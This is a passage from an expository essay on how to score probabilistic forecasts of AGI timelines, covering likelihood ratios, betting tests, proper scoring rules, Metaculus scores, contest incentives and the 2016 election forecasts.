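A reader who thought A and B equally likely to be right now has odds of 6 to 1 for B, or a probability of about 86%. A reader who began with odds of 9 to 1 for A now has odds of 9 to 6, which still favour A. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 in favour of A. Either outcome is evidence about the forecasters without contradicting either of them, and no one has to pick a cutoff.

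Nora and Ivo both gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so whether it arrives by then cannot favour one forecast over the other, though the year it arrives might.

A serious objection is that some rival hypothesis always does better. The statistician George Barnard pointed out that one can always propose that things had to turn out as they did. After ten coin tosses, the hypothesis that this exact sequence was inevitable beats the hypothesis of a fair coin by 1,024 to 1. A critic who is allowed to invent the rival afterwards can therefore make any forecaster look bad. This is a good reason to compare only forecasts made before the outcome. The number of forecasts also matters, because among hundreds of forecasters someone will have been lucky.

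The ratio also measures only relative performance. A forecaster who gave the outcome 0.6% beats one who gave it 0.1% by the same 6 to 1, but a reader might reasonably ignore both.

### Betting against a forecast

A critic can test a forecaster's probabilities by betting against them, even without a rival forecaster. Glenn Shafer proposes such a test in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), building on his work with Vladimir Vovk. The test treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices. If he gives an event a 10% chance, he must be willing to sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The critic spends $1 on any mixture of these tickets. Her betting score is the factor by which she multiplies her money, and a large score is evidence against the forecaster. The money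 can be imaginary, but she must declare her bet before the outcome is known.

Suppose she agrees with B that the chance is 60%, and splits her dollar accordingly. Sixty cents buys six tickets on the event, and the other 40 cents buys about 0.44 of a ticket against it. She ends up with $6 if the event happens and 44 cents if it doesn't. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios for B over A. Shafer proves that every bet corresponds to some rival set of probabilities, and that the score is the likelihood ratio of that rival to the forecaster.

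She could have spent the whole dollar on the event and won $10. But if it had not happened, she would have had nothing left for the next question. Her money carries over from one question to the next, so the scores multiply, and splitting it according to her own beliefs makes it grow fastest in the long run. (This comes from maximising the expected logarithm of her money, which connects betting to the log score.)

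We can easily calculate how much luck could explain. Suppose the forecaster's probabilities are right, and the critic starts with $1 and bets on a series of questions without ever borrowing.

1. She buys every ticket at its true expected value. Whatever she buys, her expected money after the next question equals the money she has now.
2. Let her stop as soon as she has $20. Stopping just means betting nothing from then on, so her expected final sum is still $1.
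3. Call the chance that she ever reaches $20 q. If she does, she finishes with at least $20. If she doesn't, she finishes with at least nothing.
4. Her expected final sum is therefore at least 20 × q. Since it is also $1, q is at most 1/20.

By the same reasoning, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by c is at most 1/c, however many questions there are and however cleverly the critic bets. This is called Ville's inequality. It means she can stop when she is ahead, or carry on when she is behind, without invalidating the test. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because anyone who keeps collecting data and rechecking will eventually get a significant result.

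Shafer suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. These thresholds are also conventions, but the critic reports the score rather than a verdict, and everybody knows that a bet can succeed by luck.

The odds also limit how much evidence one event can provide. A bet on an outcome the forecaster gave probability p can multiply the stake by at most 1/p. Against Nora's 50% for 2030, the best possible score is 2, so a critic would have to stake everything on five such questions in a row and win them all to get past 20. One event can produce a score of 20 only if the forecaster gave it 5% or less. Even when two forecasts differ widely, reaching 20 may take several questions. If B's 60% is right and A's 10% is wrong, a critic who bets on B's side can expect to roughly double her money each time (on a logarithmic average), so she would need about four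 similar questions.

Betting also deals with cherry-picking. Suppose a critic tests 20 of a forecaster's predictions, betting $1 on each, and finds one case in which something with a 5% chance happened. She gets $20 from that bet. But if she lost the other 19, she has spent $20 in total, so her overall score is 1 and she has no evidence against the forecaster.

The AI Futures Project's failed forecast gave the outcome a 4% chance, so a critic who had bet on that outcome beforehand would have multiplied their money by 25. But because bets must come first, no critic could have placed this one if Lifland and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.7 only after they had derived that figure. Shafer recommends shrinking the score in such cases, and his rule (one divided by the square root of the probability, minus one) turns 25 into 4. He admits that he likes this rule only because it is easy to remember.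 Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, calls it "most unnatural" and prefers the natural logarithm, which would give about 3.2. Both results fall a little short of the 5 that might merit attention. The group was right to look for mistakes in the model, but the miss alone is weak evidence.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

The critic's score depends only on the probabilities that the forecaster announced and on what happened. The statistician Philip Dawid argued that any assessment of a forecaster should work this way, and called this the prequential principle. (*Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* gives an overview of his work on how probability models relate to reality.) It doesn't matter whether the forecaster used a model or a hunch, or what she would have said if events had gone differently. This makes it easier to score AI forecasts, since nobody knows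 what Nora would have said in that case.

A scorer who ignores how a forecaster arrived at her numbers can be fooled. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that people can fake calibration. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that someone who knows nothing about the process being forecast can use a random device to produce forecasts that will pass a calibration test whatever happens.

One such method works roughly like this. A charlatan forecasts rain in steps of 10 percentage points and keeps a record for each step. It can't have rained too rarely on the days when he said 0%, or too often on the days when he said 100%, so there must be either a step with a perfect record or two neighbouring steps with opposite errors. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the days when he said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when he said 50%. He then chooses between 40% and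 50% at random. Rain would make the 40% record worse and the 50% record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds on his random choice, these effects cancel out in expectation, so no pattern of weather can keep pushing his record away from calibration.

The trick needs a long series of questions, and the forecaster must learn each answer before he makes the next forecast. The weather also must not depend on the outcome of his random choice. Someone who forecasts the arrival of AGI has no such series of questions.

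*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are less informative than what she knows. For example, if the chance of rain is 20% on half of all days and 80% on the rest, an expert who can tell which days are which can still forecast 50% every day and be perfectly calibrated.

Alvaro Sandroni's result from 2003 covers far more than calibration. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes it as showing that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, then a completely ignorant one can devise forecasts likely to pass whatever the outcomes. The reasoning resembles that of a two-player game. If the ignorant forecaster knew which process generated the data, he could announce its probabilities and pass. Since he has a good answer to each process, a standard theorem about such games gives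 him a single randomised strategy that works against all of them.

This holds only if the informed expert is likely to pass the test whatever the true process is, the forecaster knows the test, and the tester judges one forecaster alone. Eran Shmaya later extended the result to all tests that follow the prequential principle.

With only one yes-or-no question, the ignorant forecaster can pass without randomising. Suppose a test must give an expert who states the true probability at least a 95% chance of passing. If the true probability is 50%, the tester can't fail her for either outcome, because each happens half the time. So anyone who says 50% always passes. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can therefore pass any such test by giving AGI by 2030 a 50% chance.

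Forecasters can also beat tests based on betting, and *A nonmanipulable test* cites Vovk and Shafer themselves among those who showed this. A forecaster who knows that the critic will bet as though the chance were 60% can say 60%, and the critic will neither win nor lose money. The critic's failure to make money therefore doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything.

There are ways to prevent manipulation, but they have demanding requirements. *A nonmanipulable test* constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot beat. Since prequential tests are all open to manipulation, this test has to use more than the forecasts the expert actually made, such as what she would have said after other outcomes. A forecaster could provide that by publishing a complete model, but not by publishing only a few dates. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* keeps the prequential principle and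 instead assumes that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. That assumption is hard to believe about AI progress, because each year's systems build on the last.

### Why a rival is harder to fool

Comparing forecasters is a more practical solution. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a cross-calibration test, in which the tester groups days by what every forecaster said. She might look at the days when Ann gave a 40% chance of rain and Bob gave 70%. If Ann knows the true chances, it will rain on about 40% of those days, and Bob's 70% will look wrong even if his forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. Bob can't make his errors cancel out within each group, because the groups depend on what Ann knows.

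An informed forecaster is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever strategies the others use. If she takes part, an ignorant forecaster has no chance of passing except for a set of processes that is "small" in a technical, topological sense. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) reports a similar result for comparing two experts. Either the test identifies the informed expert, or the ignorant expert's forecasts were close to hers, so his ignorance did little harm.

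Ville's inequality explains why the likelihood ratio protects an informed forecaster. If Ann's probabilities are right, Bob's forecasts amount to a strategy for betting against her, and the chance that the ratio in his favour ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however he randomises. Saying 50% doesn't protect Bob either. If Ann says 90% and the event happens, the ratio is 1.8 in her favour, and it tends to grow with every question on which she knows more than he does.

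This comparison assumes that at least one forecaster is informed. If none is, as may well be the case with AGI, the ratio only shows who was less wrong. The forecasters must also give probabilities for the same event. Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree enough that a single year's outcome would noticeably favour one of them, but they use different definitions, so an AI system released in 2027 might satisfy one definition and not the other.

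## Proper scoring rules

The likelihood ratio compares two forecasters on the same event. To rank many forecasters over many questions, a scorer needs a rule that turns each probability and its outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters even before the outcomes are known, because forecasters who know how they will be scored may change the probabilities they report.

### A rule that rewards exaggeration

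The most obvious penalty is absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Nora gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If she reports some probability r, she loses 1 − r if it arrives and r if it doesn't, so she expects to lose

0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

The larger r is, the smaller her expected penalty, so she should report 100%. This lowers her expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30. If she believed 30%, she should report 0%. Under this rule, everyone whose belief isn't exactly 50% would report 0% or 100%, and the scorer could not tell someone who believes 55% from someone who believes 95%.

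Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same rule as a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six. A forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% earns 0.80.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score, calculated from her own probabilities, by reporting what she believes. It is strictly proper if any other report lowers her expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

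### Two rules that reward honesty

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the error. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Lower is better. To find the best report, differentiate with respect to r:

−2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 2(r − p)

If Nora believes an event has probability p and reports r, her expected penalty under the Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for reporting 60% or 80%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

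*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that the expected Brier score is lowest only when the forecasts equal the true probabilities. Even then, it is usually above zero. If the true probability is 50%, someone who knows this and forecasts 50% will score 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. Its expected value is

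p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

and the derivative is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r))

This is positive below p and negative above it, so forecasters again maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Nora expects −0.61 if she reports 70% and −0.76 if she reports 90%. If she reports 100%, she expects minus infinity, because she has given zero probability to an outcome she believes has a 30% chance of happening.

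A proper scoring rule only removes the incentive to lie for a better score. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that paying people by a proper rule works directly only if they want to maximise their expected payment and value money equally whatever happens. AI forecasters may not meet either condition. The head of an AI company can gain far more from investors who believe in a short timeline than from any scoring rule, and someone who expects AGI to make money worthless has little reason to care about a payment made when AGI arrives.

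### Why there are many proper rules

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, all of which make an honest forecaster's expected score a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of her belief p. This can be seen on a graph with p along the bottom and expected score up the side, where higher is better. Any fixed report r earns one score if the event doesn't happen and another if it does, so its expected score is a straight line from the first score at p = 0 to the second at p = 1. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. The curve of honest scores therefore meets each report's line at p = r and lies on or above it everywhere else, so the curve must be convex.

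This also works in reverse. Take any bowl-shaped curve G, draw the line that touches it at r, and read off the line's height at each end:

score if the event happens = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

score if it doesn't = G(r) − rG′(r)

G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score. McCarthy and Savage developed this result for questions with a fixed list of answers, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to forecasts of almost any kind, including dates.

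If part of the curve is straight, a forecaster can make some false reports without lowering her expected score. This happens with the zero-one score, which gives her a point if the outcome she rated most likely happens. People often use this rule informally when they check whether a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. The rule is proper, but a forecaster who believes 90% can say 51% and expect the same score, so she has no reason to be precise.

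### How much extreme confidence should cost

Two forecasters give an event 5% and 0.1%. Their scores depend on what happens:

| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.000001 |
| Log score if the event happens | −3.0 | −6.9 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −0.05 | −0.001 |

If the event happens, the two forecasters get nearly the same Brier score, because both gave it a probability close to zero. Their log scores are far apart, because one forecaster's probability was 50 times the other's.

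The two rules can therefore rank two forecasters differently even in the long run. If such events happen 2% of the time, the forecaster who says 0.1% gets a better average Brier score than the one who says 5%, because 0.1% is closer to 2%. But the 5% forecaster gets the better average log score, because he overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5, while the 0.1% forecaster understates it by a factor of 20.

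Someone acting on the forecasts can choose between the rules by asking which errors would change a decision. A government might pay for a costly safeguard if it thinks the chance of a disaster is above some threshold. Forecasts of 5% and 0.1% lead to different decisions only if the threshold lies between them. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes-or-no question is, under mild conditions, a weighted sum over all such thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 100 at 1% and 4 at 50%.

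The log score is therefore better for rare events with serious consequences. Metaculus gives this reason for using it, since forecasting such events is one of the site's main aims. The Brier score is better when an extreme probability may result from carelessness or when the question itself is unreliable. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a panel will wrongly announce AGI, a forecaster who ignores this and gives AGI 0.1% could lose heavily on the log score without having been wrong about AI. Metaculus limits such losses by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

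The log and Brier scores also differ when there are three or more possible outcomes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) scores six imaginary forecasts of a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One forecaster gave a Brazilian win 55% and a draw 45%, and another gave a win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. The first has the better log score because he gave the win a higher probability, but the second has the slightly better Brier score because she spread her error over two outcomes instead of one. With at least three outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that ignores how a forecaster divided her probability among the outcomes that didn't happen.

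This also connects it to evidence. Subtracting one log score from another gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

ln 0.05 − ln 0.001 = ln(0.05 / 0.001) = ln 50 ≈ 3.9

Over several questions, the likelihood ratios multiply and the log scores add, provided each later probability is conditional on the earlier answers. Good called this sum the weight of evidence. A lead of 3.0 on the log score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20, so Ville's inequality limits how often luck could produce it. A lead on the Brier score can't be read as a likelihood ratio in this way.

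### Calibration without information

A single average also hides why a forecaster did well or badly. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. It measures calibration, and despite its name, zero is the best score. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

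Say three forecasters predict whether ten AI milestones will happen within a year, and five do:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lena | 80% for five, of which four happen, and 20% for five, of which one happens | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Otto | 100% for Lena's first five and 0% for her second five | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

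Max is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are no help to anyone who wants to know which milestones to prepare for. Otto is badly overconfident and still gets a better Brier score than Max, because he sorted the milestones as well as Lena did. (On the log score Otto would come last with minus infinity.)

A reader who knows Otto's habits could treat his 100% as 80% and his 0% as 20%, which would turn his forecasts into Lena's. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of correction to define reliability and resolution. Correcting Otto's forecasts improves his score from 0.20 to 0.16, and the difference of 0.04 is his reliability. Always stating the overall frequency would score 0.25, which is 0.09 worse than his corrected score, and that difference is his resolution. No such correction can help Max because, as Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical adjustment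 can improve reliability but not resolution.

Ten forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, though. If Lena's first five milestones were independent and each really had an 80% chance, exactly four would happen only 41% of the time. Luck alone would give her an expected reliability term of 0.032, nearly as bad as Otto's. Most AI forecasters have a short record, so a critic who calls one of them badly calibrated may only be describing luck. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores split into similar parts, so switching to the log score would not remove this problem.

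### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

Nora's forecast is a probability curve over dates, and checking only whether AGI arrived by 2030 would ignore most of it. There are three common ways to score the rest.

The log density score is ln f(T), the natural logarithm of the forecast's probability density (probability per year) at the arrival date T. Nora gives 2031–2035 a 20% probability, or 4% per year if she spreads it evenly, so an arrival in that period would score ln 0.04, or −3.2. Measuring density per month would lower everyone's score by the same amount, so only the differences between forecasters' scores are meaningful.

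Scoring a forecast by the density itself, without the logarithm, is the naive rule from the die example, and Gneiting and Raftery show how misleading it can be. They examined about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, in which the typical error was about 1.55 times the stated spread. They then widened or narrowed the spread to find which width scored best. Under the four proper scores they tried, the best width was between 1.6 and 2.4 times the original. Under the raw density, it was a twentieth of the original, so overconfident forecasters would have improved their scores by becoming far more confident.

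The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative probability instead. For any date t, F(t) is the forecast for the question "Will it have happened by t?", and that forecast has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these scores over all dates:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

The term 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the arrival date and 1 from then on. The CRPS is measured in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years by which the forecast missed. If a forecaster gives cumulative probabilities for only a few dates, the scorer can add the Brier scores for those dates to get the ranked probability score.

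The CRPS doesn't work for anyone who thinks AGI may never arrive. Nora's curve levels off at 90% or a little more, so if AGI arrives, every later year adds a small penalty and the total is infinite. The scorer has to stop the integral at some year, and the choice of year affects the result.

The quantile score, or pinball score, suits surveys that collect only a few dates, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points in the AI Impacts survey. If q is the date a respondent gave for probability α, the penalty is

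α(T − q) if the event happens after q

(1 − α)(q − T) if it happens before q

If she names a date slightly later than q, the penalty grows at the rate 1 − α if the event has happened by q and shrinks at the rate α if it hasn't. By her own probabilities, the expected change is

(1 − α)F(q) − α(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − α

which is zero when F(q) = α, at her true date. For a median, the penalty is half the absolute error. So absolute error, which made Nora exaggerate her probability, is a perfectly good way to score a median date.

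Here is how Nora and her colleague Ivo would score for each of three arrival dates. Nora spreads her probability evenly within each period of her table, and Ivo assumes the same hazard every year. The CRPS integral stops at the end of 2100, and the quantile score is the sum of the penalties for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

| AGI arrives | Log density (higher is better) | CRPS in years (lower is better) | Quantile score in years (lower is better) |
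|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2027 | Nora −1.6, Ivo −1.8 | Nora 4.3, Ivo 2.4 | Nora 9.1, Ivo 3.1 |
| End of 2032 | Nora −3.2, Ivo −2.8 | Nora 3.3, Ivo 1.4 | Nora 8.4, Ivo 2.3 |
| End of 2060 | Nora −6.3, Ivo −7.6 | Nora 18.6, Ivo 25.4 | Nora 22.4, Ivo 37.0 |

If AGI arrives in 2027, Nora has a better log score than Ivo because she gave that year more probability, but she does worse on the other two scores. The CRPS penalizes her for every later year in which she thought AGI might not have arrived, including 1.3 years for the period after 2045. Most of her quantile score penalty comes from her 90% date, the end of 2100.

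Statisticians disagree about whether near misses should count. José Bernardo argued that only the probability a scientist gave to a small interval around the true value should matter. Atmospheric scientists have favoured rules that also give credit for probability placed nearby. Metaculus found its users about evenly split and kept the log score. The log density is better for deciding which forecaster to believe, because its differences are still log likelihood ratios. The CRPS rewards near misses, which makes sense for a planner who would be almost as well prepared for 2033 as for 2032.

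Scoring by log density has a weakness that appeared in a 2005 forecasting contest. If the answer can take only certain values, a forecaster can put an extremely tall, narrow spike of density on each one and get a very high score. A date question that always resolves on the first of the month would allow the same trick. Metaculus limits how sharp a forecast can be and adds a small amount of density everywhere to prevent very low scores.

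### Skill against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.05 sounds excellent. But if only 5% of the events happened, someone who said 5% every time would score 0.0475. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, and forecasters often report skill relative to a baseline instead:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

If the baseline is always to say 50%, Lena's skill is 0.36, Otto's is 0.20 and Max's is zero.

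Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which compare a forecast's score with a baseline's, are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. This can happen when the scorer calculates the baseline from the outcomes. The baseline's score is then small when nearly all the questions turn out the same way, so errors count for more in those cases, and forecasters can gain by shifting their probabilities towards such a result. The benefit shrinks as the number of independent questions grows. The scorer can avoid the problem altogether by fixing the baseline in advance.

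Weather forecasters can use historical averages as a baseline, but nobody has a historical average for AGI. Metaculus's Baseline score compares each forecast with an even spread over the possible answers, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question and a flat distribution on a date question. For yes-or-no questions the published numbers follow the formula

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

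A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't. If she really believes 80%, her expected score is +28 if she reports 80% and −34 if she reports 99%.

A flat distribution is a weak baseline, and how weak depends partly on the range the question's writer chooses. Moving the end of the range from 2100 to 2200 lowers the baseline's density in every year through 2100, so a forecaster who concentrates on the 2030s will beat it by more if AGI arrives then, even though the forecast is no better.

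The Peer score uses the other forecasters as the baseline. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If the only two forecasters gave an event 10% and 60%, and it happened, their Peer scores are −179 and +179, where 179 is 100 times the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio, 6. Since the scores on each question add up to zero, nobody gains from choosing easy questions. But a good Peer score can also mean that the other forecasters did badly.

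Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can close early only if the answer is yes. If the average covered only the days before closing, a forecaster could exploit this by starting at nearly 100% and lowering her forecast later. An early yes would give her a very high average, and if the event never happened, the early days would be a small part of a long record. To prevent this, Metaculus counts a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so that each day has the same weight whatever happens.

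### Scoring a market

Hanson's market scoring rule combines a scoring rule with a betting market. Anyone may change the single public forecast, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one.

For example, a sponsor opens a question at 10% and offers $100 per point of log score. One trader raises the forecast to 30%, and a second raises it to 60%. If the event doesn't happen, they lose $25 and $56 respectively. If it does, the first trader gets 100 × ln(30/10), or $110, and the second gets 100 × ln(60/30), or $69. The sponsor then pays $179 in total, the same as she would have paid one trader for moving the forecast from 10% to 60%. The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so her cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade.

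An ordinary bet needs someone willing to take the other side, and that person can be hard to find for an obscure question about AI. Here a trader can act alone, and he expects a profit whenever his belief differs from the public forecast.

The logarithmic version is also useful for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of AGI by 2030 if there is no deliberate slowdown. A trader who bets on that changes the conditional probability but not the probability of a slowdown. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property. Such a market could therefore collect forecasts from people who know a lot about AI research and little about politics. But it would reveal less about what each person believes, since risk limits how far a trader will move the forecast, and someone who agrees with the current number has no reason to bet.

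### Why contests reward exaggeration

Most forecasting contests add up each forecaster's proper scores and give the prize to the highest total. Because only the top forecaster wins, forecasters no longer have a reason to maximise their expected scores.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, so she now thinks she has an 80% chance of winning. Andrew Landgraf took this strategy further in 2017, when he won a contest to predict American college basketball games by modelling both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searching for the entry with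 the best chance of a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far better than her rivals can gain by misreporting her beliefs, even when there are many questions. In the paper's example, she knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say about 50%. With 32 or more questions, she is more likely to win by saying 70% and 30% than by reporting anything close to her true beliefs. This lowers her expected score but also makes it less variable, which helps her because she is so far ahead that she could lose only through bad luck.

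Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest reporting strictly best. Such a contest has only as many possible results as contestants, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes in a report can't affect who wins. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on her own proper score minus the average of the others'. Honest reporting is then her best strategy, though the prize may go to someone other than the best forecaster. When there are many independent questions, they hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize as the number of questions grows.

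Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their forecasts to win one of the few prizes. In March 2024 Metaculus began dividing prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, a method it calls "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. Squaring still encourages risk-taking, because doubling a total quadruples the prize. AI questions are also rarely independent, since one breakthrough could settle a dozen at once. Metaculus can, however, give related questions less weight.

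Luck also distorts rankings that carry no prize. When Metaculus first ranked its users by average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. The site now treats anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones. Few people have 40 settled forecasts about AI timelines, so a similar ranking of AI forecasters would give nearly everyone a score close to zero.

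Public reputation works much like a winner-take-all contest, but without a fixed list of questions. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically push her probabilities towards zero or one. Journalists make this worse if they wait until something dramatic happens and then look for whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasts only when an extreme event occurred is bound to discredit skilful forecasters if the events are hard to predict. For example, someone who announces every January that AGI is certain to arrive that year will have a perfect record if journalists check only the year it arrives. To score him fairly, they would also have to count the years when it didn't.

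## Defending a missed forecast as an unlikely outcome

Suppose Nora gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening in 2027, and it happens. She can reply that events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and this was one of them. This reply is the tail defence (the tails are the thin ends of a probability distribution). A forecaster who never needs it is doing something wrong, even though it often sounds like an excuse. If Nora gave 10% to each of 50 unrelated events and none of them happened, her probabilities were almost certainly too high, because if they were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

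A single miss therefore can't show that Nora was wrong, but it should lower our trust in her. A reader might start out 80% sure that her forecast of 10% was sound, and give the other 20% to a rival's forecast of 60%. The event was six times as likely under the rival's forecast, so once it happens, the reader's odds in Nora's favour fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 6. Her defence then has a 40% chance of being true. A second unrelated miss at the same odds would lower that to 10%, and a third to less than 2%.

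A forecaster can work out how often she should need to defend a miss as an unlikely outcome. If she gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, she should expect one to happen. Three or more should happen about 7% of the time, and four or more about 1% of the time.

### The 2016 election

Nearly all the published models of the 2016 American presidential election made Hillary Clinton the favourite, so their forecasters needed the tail defence when Donald Trump won. On its blog, LSE (2016) called the poll-based forecasts "wide of the mark", including those that gave Clinton only about a 70% chance. Stern (2016), in *The Models Were Telling Us Trump Could Win*, claimed that Nate Silver, whose site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance, "got the election right".

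BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists the main forecasters' predictions. The scores below cover only the national result, and the last column shows how strongly that result supports FiveThirtyEight's forecast over each of the others.

| Forecaster | Trump's chance | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Likelihood ratio for FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
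| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.50 | −1.2 | 1 |
| PollSavvy | 18% | 0.67 | −1.7 | 1.6 |
| PredictWise | 11% | 0.79 | −2.2 | 2.6 |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 0.85 | −2.5 | 3.6 |
| Huffington Post | 1.7% | 0.97 | −4.1 | 17 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 | 29 |

All six forecasters could blame bad luck, but that is much harder to believe for some than for others. If the forecast probabilities were right, FiveThirtyEight's miss was about as surprising as two coin tosses both landing heads, while Princeton's was closer to six or seven heads in a row. Someone who had thought Princeton three times as likely as FiveThirtyEight to have the right probability should have favoured FiveThirtyEight by about 10 to 1 after the result.

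Taken literally, Stern's claim is still too generous. FiveThirtyEight gave the losing candidate a 71% chance, and someone who knew nothing about politics and said 50% would have scored better on this one event than every forecaster in the table. Silver's better argument is that he had explained in advance why he gave Trump a higher chance. FiveThirtyEight recalls "weeks of abuse" from people who thought it overrated Trump's chances.

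Part of the explanation was that most state polls were wrong in the same direction, underestimating Trump. Sam Wang, who made the Princeton forecast, called more states correctly than anyone else BuzzFeed News examined, but he wrote afterwards that he had underestimated the size of this shared error by a factor of five. That mistake could account for nearly all of the gap between his forecast and Silver's. If polling error follows a bell curve and the shared error is the only uncertainty, a lead that appears to give a 99% chance of winning gives only about a 68% chance when the typical error is five times as large.

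Wang had at least made the mistake easy to find by explaining his method before the vote. The Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* describes how he reached such high confidence, starting with the sharpest possible snapshot of the state polls.

### Five misses with one cause

AI forecasters can make the same mistake as Wang, and so can their critics. Say Nora gives each of five milestones a 10% chance of happening next year, and all five happen. If the milestones are independent, the probability of this is

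0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

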